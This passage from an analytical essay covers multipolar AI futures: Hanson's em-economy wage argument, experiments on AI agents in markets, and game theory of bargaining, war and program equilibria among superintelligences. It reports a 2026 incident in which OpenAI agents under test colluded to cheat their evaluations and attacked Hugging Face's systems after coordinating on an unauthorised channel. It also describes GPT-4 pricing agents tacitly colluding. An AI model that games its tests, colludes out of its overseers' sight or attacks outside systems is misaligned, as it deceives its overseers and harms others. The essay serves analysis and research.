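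So far nobody who got ahead has stayed ahead, which is what Hanson would expect if ideas spread quickly. But short leads are safe only while progress is fairly slow. If capability doubled every week, even a seven-week lead would make a model 128 times as capable as its nearest rival. The index also can't show the lead of a company that keeps its best model private. A lead that passes among a handful of companies is evidence against a single winner, but not against power settling in a small group.

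The evidence on coordination comes from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' conduct for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board nobody had authorised. Before the attack, about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on their tests, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

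Large numbers of agents can therefore start working together without a person arranging it. In Coase's terms, coordination among AIs may already take little effort for some tasks, even without a manager or a contract. But the incident doesn't show that the agents had become a superorganism. According to SC Media UK, their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automated scorer worked. Agents with very different final goals could have cooperated on that, because they all faced the same kind of test. The investigators also found that the agents were much less reliable than human researchers and had much worse judgement. Nearly all the investigators' data came from a single week, according to Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Greenblatt works, so the incident is weak evidence about whether such an alliance would last.

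Groups of agents might also become generally intelligent before any single system does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggested this in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) and called the result a "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence). One agent might be good at finding data, another at statistics and a third at writing. By delegating to each other, they could complete projects that none could manage alone. Tomašev and colleagues therefore wanted safety rules for the markets where agents deal with each other, as well as for each agent.

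Sullivan had described human markets similarly in a 1998 post to the Extropians email list. No one person may fully understand a Boeing 747, but people can form a company that builds one, and companies in Silicon Valley constantly break up and recombine for new work. If the first superintelligence were a network like this, no single project would hold the lead. But a single system that could do all the jobs more cheaply might replace the network.

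We can't tell how many powers there are by counting AI models, and counting their owners isn't reliable either. Grace pointed out that one AI program could do most of the world's work without having a decisive strategic advantage, because its copies might serve thousands of owners with different aims. In the July incident, agents that all worked for one company formed an alliance the company had not planned.

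## What would an economy of copyable minds look like?

If no single mind takes control, many minds will have to share resources and do business with one another. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to work out what their economy would be like. It assumes that ems, human minds emulated in software, become cheap before anyone builds another kind of AI that can do everything people can, and that nobody understands their brains well enough to redesign them much. Most ems would run about a thousand times as fast as a human, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Hanson told John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that he wanted to show how much anyone can learn about the future by consistently applying standard theories to one specific scenario. He thought a scenario deserved a book if it had at least a one per cent chance of happening.

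### Wages at the cost of copying

Suppose it costs a dollar an hour to rent the hardware that runs one em. A skilled em lawyer earns 50 dollars an hour because there are few of them. A second copy of this lawyer also costs a dollar an hour and can earn nearly 50, so somebody will make one, and then another. But employers have less valuable work for each extra lawyer, so they will hire more only if the wage falls. Say that at an hourly wage of $w$ dollars, the number of lawyers they want is

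$$N = \frac{50{,}000}{w}$$

At 50 dollars an hour, they hire 1,000 lawyers. At 10 dollars they hire 5,000, and another copy still earns 9 dollars an hour more than it costs. Copying stays profitable until 50,000 lawyers are at work and the wage has fallen to one dollar. Human wages don't fall like this, because raising and training another lawyer takes decades and few people have the talent.

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, quoted the book's version of this argument on the blog Econlib. Hanson calls the outcome "Malthusian", after Malthus's argument that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. For an em, subsistence means computers, energy and cooling. Talent would no longer earn much extra, since the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as the worst. Employers now hire few lawyers because lawyers cost more than janitors. With most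 of that pay gap gone, they would hire relatively more lawyers.

The wage follows the cost of renting hardware. If millions of new ems pushed the rent up to three dollars an hour, the wage would be three dollars too, and the owners of the hardware would get the difference.

Hanson stated that this result assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. The first assumption is easily met, because copies of one willing lawyer can fill every vacancy, even if 999 others refuse. The second is less certain. If all em lawyers were copies of one person and agreed to limit their number to 5,000, the wage would stay at 10 dollars and together they would earn 45,000 dollars an hour more than they cost. Copies of another lawyer would then have a strong reason to undercut them.

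A human lawyer who did the same work would also get only a dollar an hour. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson argued that people can often work alongside ordinary machines because the two are good at different things. But ems would be so similar to people that if they were much better at any jobs, they would probably be better at nearly all. He therefore expected every human to have to retire.

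### Growth, cities and clans

An economy that could copy its workers could grow as fast as it could build hardware for them. Hanson therefore looked at how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. He estimated that machine shops take one to three months to make machines similar in quantity and value to the ones they contain. Some 3D printers could print half their own parts in three days, and if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He also extrapolated from history, in which farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to somewhere between a week and a month. Hanson chose one month as his working figure, compared with about fifteen years today. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as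 large after a year.

Caplan called this Hanson's "single craziest claim" in a list of ten criticisms on Econlib. He thought hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning rules and scarce natural resources, would prevent it. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have made the same argument before farming or industry, and that obstacles had probably delayed both until people overcame them. Caplan repeated in another Econlib post that the world economy would never double in a year. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which part of the infrastructure couldn't double that fast with any amount of technology.

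Hanson's historical estimate relies on only two earlier jumps, and a printer that copies itself still needs materials and power. If one essential input takes a year to double and nothing can replace it, the economy can't keep doubling every month. But the wage argument doesn't require such fast growth. If hardware doubled only once in ten years, its owners could charge high rents, and copies would still compete until their wages just covered those rents.

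Hanson combines physics with ordinary urban economics to predict that most ems would live in a few very dense cities. Light takes a third of a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres. An em running a thousand times as fast as a human would experience that as a third of a second, so two ems could still hold a conversation at that distance. A signal from New York to Los Angeles takes at least 13 milliseconds, or 13 seconds for the em, and the reply takes just as long. In his review of the book on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander noted that a one-hour flight between the two cities would feel like forty days.

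Caplan doubted that virtual beings would have much reason to live near each other. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson answered that virtual meetings would be nearly as good as real ones, but only over short distances, and that perhaps a fifth of ems would do physical work. Signal delays over longer distances would affect any mind as fast as an em. But the assumption that such minds would need to talk often comes from an analogy with human work, and a mind that could work alone for long periods could run wherever electricity was cheapest.

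The reasoning about who would live in these cities is similarly mixed. Hanson expected most ems to be copies of the few hundred humans most productive in the em economy. This follows fairly directly from theory, because if all copies cost the same to run, employers have no reason to accept a worse one. The figure of a few hundred is a guess, however. He also expected copies of the same person to form clans, which would borrow money, bear legal responsibility and take part in politics as units. He based this on human families and organisations, but Shulman's work on superorganisms suggests that copies might be far more loyal to each other than relatives are.

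### Who would own the economy?

Low wages wouldn't make the em economy poor. Income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of hardware, land, patents and companies, and humans would own all of these at the start. If the economy doubled every month and investments grew as fast, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year.

Ems could also live on investments if they slowed down. In an example from Alexander's review, running an em at normal speed costs 100 dollars a year, and the em has saved 10 dollars. At a thousandth of normal speed, it needs ten cents a year, which its savings can earn at one per cent interest. It could continue indefinitely, experiencing about a week every twenty years.

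Caplan thought Hanson had made a bright future for humans sound frightening. Hanson wrote of robots "sidelining ordinary humans", but Caplan argued that nobody would call people marginal if they owned most of the world's wealth. He added that workers don't dominate shareholders just by outnumbering them. Hanson replied that his wording came from people at his talks who complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action. He also estimated that the share of income humans controlled would slowly fall.

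This argument was mostly about language, and it concerned humans as a group. A retired couple with shares might become enormously rich, while a bus driver with no savings would lose their only income. Hanson recommended that everyone have assets or insurance in case they lost their income. Either would help only if the ems respected human property, and Caplan doubted that ems who thought like humans would do so.

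### Would the copies stay human?

Much of the book is about how ems would live, including their friendships, love affairs and swear words. Hanson based these predictions largely on studies of human beings. But Caplan thought employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who had little personal life and never complained. If so, he said, at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong.

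Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan then lowered his estimate to 80 per cent. Hanson left out a few claims that he thought Caplan had misread or not really judged, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19. Half of the 12 depended on the assumption that ems would be robot-like.

Hanson and Caplan agreed that competition would favour the most productive workers but disagreed about what such workers are like. Hanson said that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and that in dozens of articles on productivity he had never seen a claim that robot-like workers did best in modern jobs. Caplan also asked why owners wouldn't threaten ems with pain, and noted that fear of execution had motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson replied that such threats seem useful only for routine physical labour. But all of this evidence comes from workers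 whom nobody could copy or reset. A lively colleague who builds good relationships over twenty years is valuable to a firm, but the firm might prefer someone else for an eight-hour job that ends with the copy's deletion.

Alexander expected employers to modify their ems, for example by giving them the focus that stimulant drugs produce without the side effects, or by taking control of the reward centres of their brains. He thought the modified ems would hardly differ from unconscious software. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that features such as wandering attention, friendship and the need for breaks exist because they helped our ancestors compete, and that they still help people work. He added that an em economy would want to copy people like Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding full-time job.

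Hanson may be right about friendship and still have underestimated the pressure to make smaller changes. According to figures in his book, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and rest restores it by about 1 per cent a minute, so a worker needs roughly a tenth of the day for breaks. An em that never tired could work about 11 per cent longer each day. Unlike a human with the same advantage, it could be copied, and because em wages barely cover the cost of hardware, its copies could undercut all their rivals and take over the whole industry. Below Hanson's reply, a reader made a similar point about an em that needed 10 per cent less computing power.

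Hanson's main defence was that brains are old, tangled systems that are very hard to redesign. He expected the age of em to last only a year or two, but researchers running a thousand times as fast as humans would experience that as a thousand years or more, with as many copies to experiment on as they could afford.

Alexander also doubted that ems would arrive before other human-level AI. He noted that engineers built cars without imitating muscles and planes without flapping wings, and that scientists at the time of his review were still struggling to simulate a nematode worm. Hanson had relied on informal conversations with AI experts, who said that their fields had made only 5 to 10 per cent of the necessary progress in twenty years. At the lower rate, human-level AI would take four centuries. The evidence so far favours Alexander, since nobody has emulated a human brain, while airlines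 and online marketplaces already use generative AI to help set prices. That undermines the predictions that depend on ems having human minds, but the wage argument depends only on workers being copyable.

### How far does social science reach?

In a review, the political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016) described Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* as a bet that much of social science is as universal as some concepts in physics. On this view, commodity markets in *Star Trek*'s Klingon Empire would work like those in ancient Babylon.

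In *Social Science Critics*, Hanson defended applying economics to ems on the grounds that economic theories work reasonably well for very different countries today and for people who lived thousands of years ago. The agents in formal economic models are also already quite alien, since they are perfectly rational and never forget anything. If we can learn something about humans from these models, he argued, we can plausibly learn something about ems too.

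This is a good defence of the wage argument, which requires only buyers, sellers and a known cost of copying, but it extends less easily to findings about personality and social life. Rafal Smigrodzki, a critic Hanson quoted, complained about the book's suggestion that lesbian ems might earn more money, as lesbian women do. That finding comes from particular human societies, and nothing in economic theory implies that it would hold among software copies.

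Hanson also often predicts that ems will adopt an institution because it is efficient and competition would favour it. For example, he suggests that they might make decisions using prediction markets, which he had promoted for decades with mixed success. A Washington Monthly article objected that when organisations become alike, politics and a preference for one's own kind explain this at least as well as efficiency does. Alexander pointed out that the same reasoning led the engineer John Watkins to predict in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. Hanson was less confident than his level of detail suggests. He expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions held.

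Musgrave worried that Hanson's book, *The Age of Em*, was too optimistic. Its longest description of wars between ems (emulated minds) takes up two and a half pages, although ems would have plenty to fight about. Status and clan loyalty are hard to divide, which Musgrave thought would make war more likely. War could also lead to powerful central governments, which have little place in Hanson's scenario. Such governments could limit copying or set a minimum wage, which could keep pay above the cost of hardware.

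### When labour-replacing AI raises wages

The em scenario assumes that copies can do every job, but AI might replace human labour one task at a time. Suppose each meal at a restaurant takes an hour of cooking and an hour of serving. A hundred workers produce 50 meals an hour, so each can earn at most the value of half a meal per hour. If machines take over the cooking at almost no cost, all hundred workers can serve. Output doubles, and wages can too. If machines can later do the serving as well, at an hourly cost equal to the value of a tenth of a meal, no restaurant will pay a human more than that.

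Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) analysed this kind of process in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, tasks differ in complexity and AI gradually learns harder ones. If human work includes enough tasks of ever greater complexity, AI never finishes learning them all, and wages may rise for ever. If complexity has a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs before there is enough capital to make them productive there. Resources in fixed supply, such as land, may make the fall steeper. Korinek and Suh also found that workers may share in the gains if AI speeds up innovation.

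Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy after computers can do all economically valuable work. It distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. In the model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work. A person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same job.

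Hanson used essentially the same rule, but it doesn't always produce a low wage. For an hour's work, a nurse can earn as much as the computing power needed to replace her would earn elsewhere, whether that is one dollar or 80. Even when wages are high, workers' share of total income approaches zero in Restrepo's model as computing grows. Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing. If computers supply another 100 units, workers get half of the income. If computers supply 9,900, workers get 1 per cent, although each may be paid as much as before.

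Wages can keep rising as long as people are still needed for some essential task and investment keeps up with automation. Once machines can do everything, the wage depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person and what else that computing could earn. Hanson's forecast of near-subsistence wages requires copies that can do all jobs and hardware that is cheap compared with what people need to live.

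### Markets run by AI agents

These models assume that buyers look for the best offer and that sellers compete. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents do either.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which AI assistants bought things for fictional customers from AI agents representing fictional businesses. A customer might want a restaurant that served empanadas and had free parking. The assistant didn't know at first which businesses could provide this or what they charged, so it had to search, exchange messages and compare proposals before paying.

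With ideal search results, leading models came close to the best possible outcome. They did much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so responding fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. In a market like this, a new copy offering to work for less might never get hired, and wages could stay above the cost of hardware. But this bias costs buyers money, so customers and developers have a reason to correct it.

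In the main experiment of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 each set one firm's prices over 300 periods. Each copy could see past prices and its own sales and profits, and it wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions told the copies to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

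Each unit cost 1 to produce. Under the demand formula the researchers used, the equilibrium price for a single period is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Each firm earns about 22 per period when both charge 1.47 and about 34 when both charge 1.92. If one firm cut its price from 1.92 to 1.65 while the other kept its price the same, it would earn about 41 in that period. But if the cut led to even one period with both firms charging 1.47, it would lose more than it had gained.

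Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions and compared the last 50 periods. Prices were above the competitive level with both. One version repeated that the agent should protect profitability, and total profits were close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower with the other, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. A small change in wording therefore affected prices, even though neither version told the agents to compete less.

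To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers examined the agents' notes. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent set substantially higher prices. On average, the agents also responded to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, which is how human cartels punish members who undercut them.

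More capable models seem to keep this tendency. Fish and colleagues reported similar results with GPT-5.2 in the August 2026 version of their paper. Agents can also avoid competition by dividing a market between them, as language models did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when they decided how much of several goods to produce.

Hanson assumes that ems would not organise to avoid competing, but the agents in these findings kept prices up without organising. This is usually harder with many sellers, because one of two equal sellers can at most double its sales by undercutting the other, while one of fifty might increase its sales fiftyfold. A labour market with trillions of independent ems would therefore probably be very competitive. But if most ems belonged to a few hundred clans, and only two or three of these produced excellent lawyers, those clans might each supply fewer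 copies and keep their wages well above a dollar.

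## Would superintelligent minds cooperate or fight?

An economy only works if its members would rather trade than take. Human traders can rely on courts and police for this, but independent superintelligences might have no authority above them. Even then, wanting the same things wouldn't be enough to make them fight, for a reason the political scientist James Fearon gave in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). War uses up and destroys resources, so two rational opponents should look for a settlement that gives each of them more than fighting would. Anyone who predicts a war has to explain why the two sides can't find such a settlement or can't keep to it.

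### A bargain that both sides prefer

Suppose two superintelligences, A and B, want the same 100 units of energy. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning everything, and each uses up 10 units in the war. Each can therefore expect 40 units from fighting, which is 50 minus the 10 it uses up. Any split that gives A between 40 and 60 units is better for both than war.

There is also room for a deal when one side is much stronger. Let the whole prize be worth 1, let $p$ be A's chance of winning, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the costs of war to each side. Both sides prefer peace if A's share $x$ satisfies

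$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If A has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it will insist on at least 80 units, and B will give up nearly everything because it expects nothing from fighting. These terms are terrible for B, but A still has no reason to attack. Fearon therefore rejected the common view that states fight when they expect to gain more than they lose. A expects to gain 80 units from this war, yet it would do better to accept 85 without one. He also thought the lack of a world government to prevent war was not enough of an explanation, since it doesn't explain why anyone would choose such a wasteful way to divide things. So a world of many superintelligences without a singleton could be peaceful.

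Fearon assumed that neither side likes to gamble for high stakes. This seemed safe for most national leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception, but it is less safe for artificial minds. Suppose two superintelligences each need a lot of energy for one huge project, so that each values a share $x$ of the energy at $x^2$. Half the energy is then worth only 0.25 to each, while an even chance of winning everything is worth 0.5. If war destroys value worth 0.1 to each side, fighting is worth 0.4, and neither will accept less than about 63 per cent of the energy, so no split can satisfy both. But tossing a coin for all the energy would be worth 0.5 to each, because it avoids that loss.

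Spite is harder to work around. Suppose each side counts every unit its rival gets as a loss of half a unit to itself. War becomes more attractive because the rival also loses 10 units by fighting, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 40–60 to about 47–53. If each side counts a rival's unit as a loss of a whole unit, there is no deal that both prefer to war. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton thought it unlikely that an AGI would be that spiteful, but pointed out that training could produce milder spite. If developers select the agents that score best compared with others, an agent can gain by lowering everyone else's score, even if doing so also lowers its own somewhat.

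### Secrets and bluffs

A deal can also become impossible because the two sides are too confident. If A and B each believe they have a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects 65 units from war. Satisfying both would take 130 units, but there are only 100. In general, no deal is left when their estimates add up to at least 1 plus the combined cost of war. Here the estimates add up to 1.5 and the combined cost is 0.2.

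The two estimates can't both be right, so Fearon asked how rational opponents could hold them. One possibility is that war is so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions. Fearon attributed such disagreement to bounded rationality, so greater intelligence should reduce it. The reduction might be small, though, because a more intelligent side may also face a more intelligent enemy, whose moves are harder to predict. The other possibility is private information, such as a secret weapon. But a rational side knows that its opponent has secrets too, so it should distrust its own estimate. If both sides shared what they knew, they would agree on the odds and could see which deals were better than war.

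Rivals often don't share what they know about their chances in a war because each wants a good deal as well as peace. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses. Convincing the Russians of this might have won concessions, but they had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and a detailed explanation would have revealed the plan of attack.

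War can happen even if both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A and B are equally strong and are dividing 100 units. War would cost A 10 units, but A doesn't know what it would cost B. There is a 60 per cent chance that the cost to B is 30 units and a 40 per cent chance that it is 10. A makes one demand, which B must accept or fight. B will accept a demand for 60 units in either case, but will accept a demand for 80 only if war would cost it 30. Demanding 80 gives A 64 units on average, compared with 60 from the smaller demand, so A will demand 80 and run a 40 per cent risk of war. B could announce that war would cost it only 10, but it would want to say this whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing.

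Clifton argued that AGIs might be much better than people at proving such things. They could copy themselves and let rivals inspect the copies. Being able to prove a secret can be enough to make agents reveal it. If every agent has a strength from 1 to 10 and can prove it, those at 10 will do so, because otherwise others might take them for average. Anyone who stays silent must then be a 9 or lower, so those at 9 will prove it too, and so on down the scale.

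This stops working if the proof also reveals a weakness a rival could exploit. Clifton suggested that copies of both sides could inspect one another in isolation and report only what the bargain required. A side could also reveal its secrets only after its rival had committed not to misuse them. Without such a commitment, revealing anything can be a mistake. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, studied a government that makes offers to rebels of unknown strength. Weak rebels might want to accept an offer, but accepting shows that they are weak, and the government can then offer them less.

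A superintelligence may also be unable to prove some things about itself to a rival. Clifton noted that a vast civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that use a lot of computing power. The paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* lists similar obstacles between people and AI systems, whose abilities are hard to measure and whose workings are hard to interpret. Two AIs with very different designs might have the same trouble with each other.

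### Promises nobody can enforce

Two sides may be unable to trust each other's promises even if they keep no secrets from each other. Fearon imagined two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can rely on a truce without a sheriff to enforce it. Repeated meetings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

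Whether superintelligences would face this problem depends on how much the attacker gains by striking first. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units, each would lose 10 units by fighting, and whichever attacks first has a 55 per cent chance of winning everything. Attacking is then worth 45 units, so both sides will prefer peace if each gets between 45 and 55. If the attacker's chance rises to 65 per cent, attacking is worth 55 units to either side, and peace would require 110 units when there are only 100. Fearon doubted that this reasoning alone had often caused wars. In 1914, European leaders believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thought a first-strike advantage mostly made other problems more dangerous, because it left fewer deals that both sides would accept.

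He took shifts in power more seriously. Suppose a source yields 100 units of energy a year for three years, and the winner of a war gets everything from then on. A and B are equally strong now, but from next year A will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. If B attacks now, it expects 140 units (half of 300, minus the 10 it loses by fighting). If B waits, the most A can give it this year is 100 units. After that, B could expect only 10 units from fighting over the remaining 200, so A would have no reason to offer it much more. Waiting is therefore worth about 110 units to B, so it attacks. Both would have preferred 150 units each, but B can't count on A to keep sharing equally once A is stronger. B has this reason to attack even if it doesn't expect A ever to attack, because the peace it would later have to accept is bad enough.

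Power could shift much faster among superintelligences than among states, because software can improve and spread in weeks. The rising side could prevent war by giving up some of its new strength, for instance by handing over computers, much as states that gained territory compensated their rivals. Superintelligences might also have better ways to make promises binding than states do. Clifton suggested that they could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. They might also merge or rewrite their own goals.

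He gave two reasons why they might not do this in time. Designing a trustworthy successor might take so long that whoever tried it would fall behind. AIs might also become able to start destructive wars before they could inspect each other or redesign themselves, and until then they might be little better than people at keeping the peace. So extra intelligence may eventually solve the commitment problem, but only after the most dangerous period.

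Fearon's remaining cause of war is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne or a holy site. He found this less convincing, because the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, described a lottery that two powers might find fairer than a coin toss. If they trust the same war simulator and one power wins 70 per cent of the simulations, they can run it once more and give the prize to whoever wins. Each has the same chance of winning as in a real war and avoids the losses from fighting. But the loser must accept the result instead of starting a real war. Powell (2006) therefore argued that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem.

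We can't predict from these causes when a war will happen. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis became a war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example where A demands 80 units, someone who knew everything A knew could calculate a 40 per cent chance of war but couldn't predict whether war would come.

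### Programs that read each other

If superintelligences could read one another's code, they might not need an outside authority to enforce their promises. Game theorists usually illustrate this with the *prisoner's dilemma*, the kind of game the two farmers played at their well. Pumping gently is cooperating, and pumping hard is defecting. Each farmer gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1.

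In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game so that each player submits a computer program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player can gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both farmers submit it, each gets 3. A farmer who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 2. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, even if the farmers play only once.

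This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy of the program makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. Two superintelligences that developed separately would be very unlikely to write identical programs unless they had agreed on the text beforehand.

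*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that reason about what the other program will do instead of comparing texts. One of these, *FairBot*, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that such a program will cooperate.

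When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out how a result in logic called *Löb's theorem* resolves this. Let $P$ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let $\Box P$ mean that $P$ has a proof. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that $\Box P$ implies $P$, it can prove $P$ itself:

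$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } \vdash P$$

FairBot meets this condition because if $P$ had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, making $P$ true. The theorem then guarantees that $P$ has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate. Two FairBots written in different styles can also cooperate, provided that each can reason about the other's code.

Searching for proofs could take a very long time, and Critch's paper extended the approach to agents with limited computing power. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoided proofs altogether. His program cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise it does what its opponent would do against it, which it can find out by simulating the opponent. If the opponent is the same kind of program, it simulates the first in turn, and so on. With a 5 per cent chance of stopping at each level, the chain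 lasts about 20 levels on average. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies the one it simulated, so they all cooperate. Oesterheld compared this to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. A farmer who always defected against Oesterheld's program would get 4 in 5 per cent of games and 2 in the rest, an average of 2.1, and so would do better to cooperate and get 3.

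Outcomes can be hard to predict even when programs can read each other's code. Consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It looks more generous than FairBot, yet it defects against its own copy. Let $Q$ be the statement that it defects against its copy. If $Q$ had a proof, the program would find it and defect, which would make $Q$ true. By Löb's theorem, $Q$ therefore has a proof, and both copies defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, presented several counterintuitive results about programs and institutions that can read each other's rules. They thought game theory was still poorly equipped for this subject, since people find it hard to foresee the outcome of even a single game.

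### Why rationality permits almost anything

Once cooperation is possible in equilibrium, many other results usually are too. Suppose the farmers meet at the well every day, and each will pump gently until somebody pumps hard, after which both will pump hard for ever. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a farmer values a day's result compared with the same result one day earlier. A farmer has no reason to break the arrangement if

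$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

The left side is the value of getting 3 every day, and the right side is the value of getting 4 once and 2 on every later day. The condition holds when $\delta$ is at least 1/2, so farmers who care enough about the future can cooperate without a contract.

But the same threat can support an unfair arrangement. Suppose that on two days out of every five, the first farmer pumps hard while the second pumps gently, and on the other three days both pump gently. The first farmer averages 3.4 and the second 2.2. If the second farmer rebels, both will pump hard forever and the second will get 2, so a sufficiently patient second farmer will put up with the arrangement. Both farmers pumping hard every day from the start is also an equilibrium.

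The *folk theorem* for repeated games generalises this. If the players are patient enough, almost any possible set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In the well game, each farmer can guarantee itself 2 by pumping hard. Most versions of the theorem concern payoffs, but Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, examined observable behaviour. He found that equilibrium places virtually no restrictions on how the players behave over a limited stretch of an endlessly repeated game. Nearly anything we saw two superintelligences do over a century could therefore be part of some rational plan.

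Tennenholtz proved a similar theorem for program games played only once. Each program contains a plan for everyone and a punishment for any player whose program has a different text. For example, one farmer's program could pump hard with a probability of 40 per cent while the other's always pumped gently. Their expected payoffs would again be 3.4 and 2.2, and the second farmer would get at most 2 by submitting a different program. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) notes, the proof relies on comparing texts, so it has the same weakness as the program that cooperates only with its copy. Other researchers have proved versions with fewer restrictions. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, for instance, allows general programs and reduces a player's payoff the longer their program runs.

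The folk theorems therefore support a prediction that rational superintelligences *could* cooperate, but not that they *would*. To predict which equilibrium they will reach, we also need to know, for example, their history, what they expect of each other or what they consider fair. People who divide a prize often settle on equal shares, but it isn't clear what equal shares would be between one mind and a billion copies of another. The theorems also assume that everyone survives to carry out the punishments. If one superintelligence could destroy the other in a single move, they would be in the same position as the gunslingers.

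### Racing to commit

When several deals are possible, each side can gain by making itself unable to accept the ones it doesn't like. The standard example is the game of *Chicken*, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves is humiliated. In Clifton's version, both get 0 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and get −10 each. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, where the other can see it, leaves the other no sensible choice but to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to do this first, and if both do it at once, they crash.

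Clifton credits Daniel Kokotajlo with the term *commitment race* for this kind of situation among AIs. It can end badly even if neither side is foolish. With these payoffs, a driver should go straight if the other has more than a 90 per cent chance of swerving. If each driver reasonably puts that chance at 95 per cent, both will go straight.

In the dispute over energy, A and B might each commit to refusing any deal that gives them less than 60 units. Either commitment would have worked against a flexible opponent, but together they lead to a war that leaves each side with 40 units on average. Clifton stressed that better ways to prove things and make promises don't solve this problem, because an agent may still have to commit before it knows what others have committed to. They could even make it worse, because an agent that can bind itself more reliably can also make more convincing threats,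 which it may then have to carry out.

Watching each other closely could help or harm. If each side can see the other preparing to commit, it may be able to object in time. But transparency also makes commitments more useful for coercion. In a game of chicken, a driver has less reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen.

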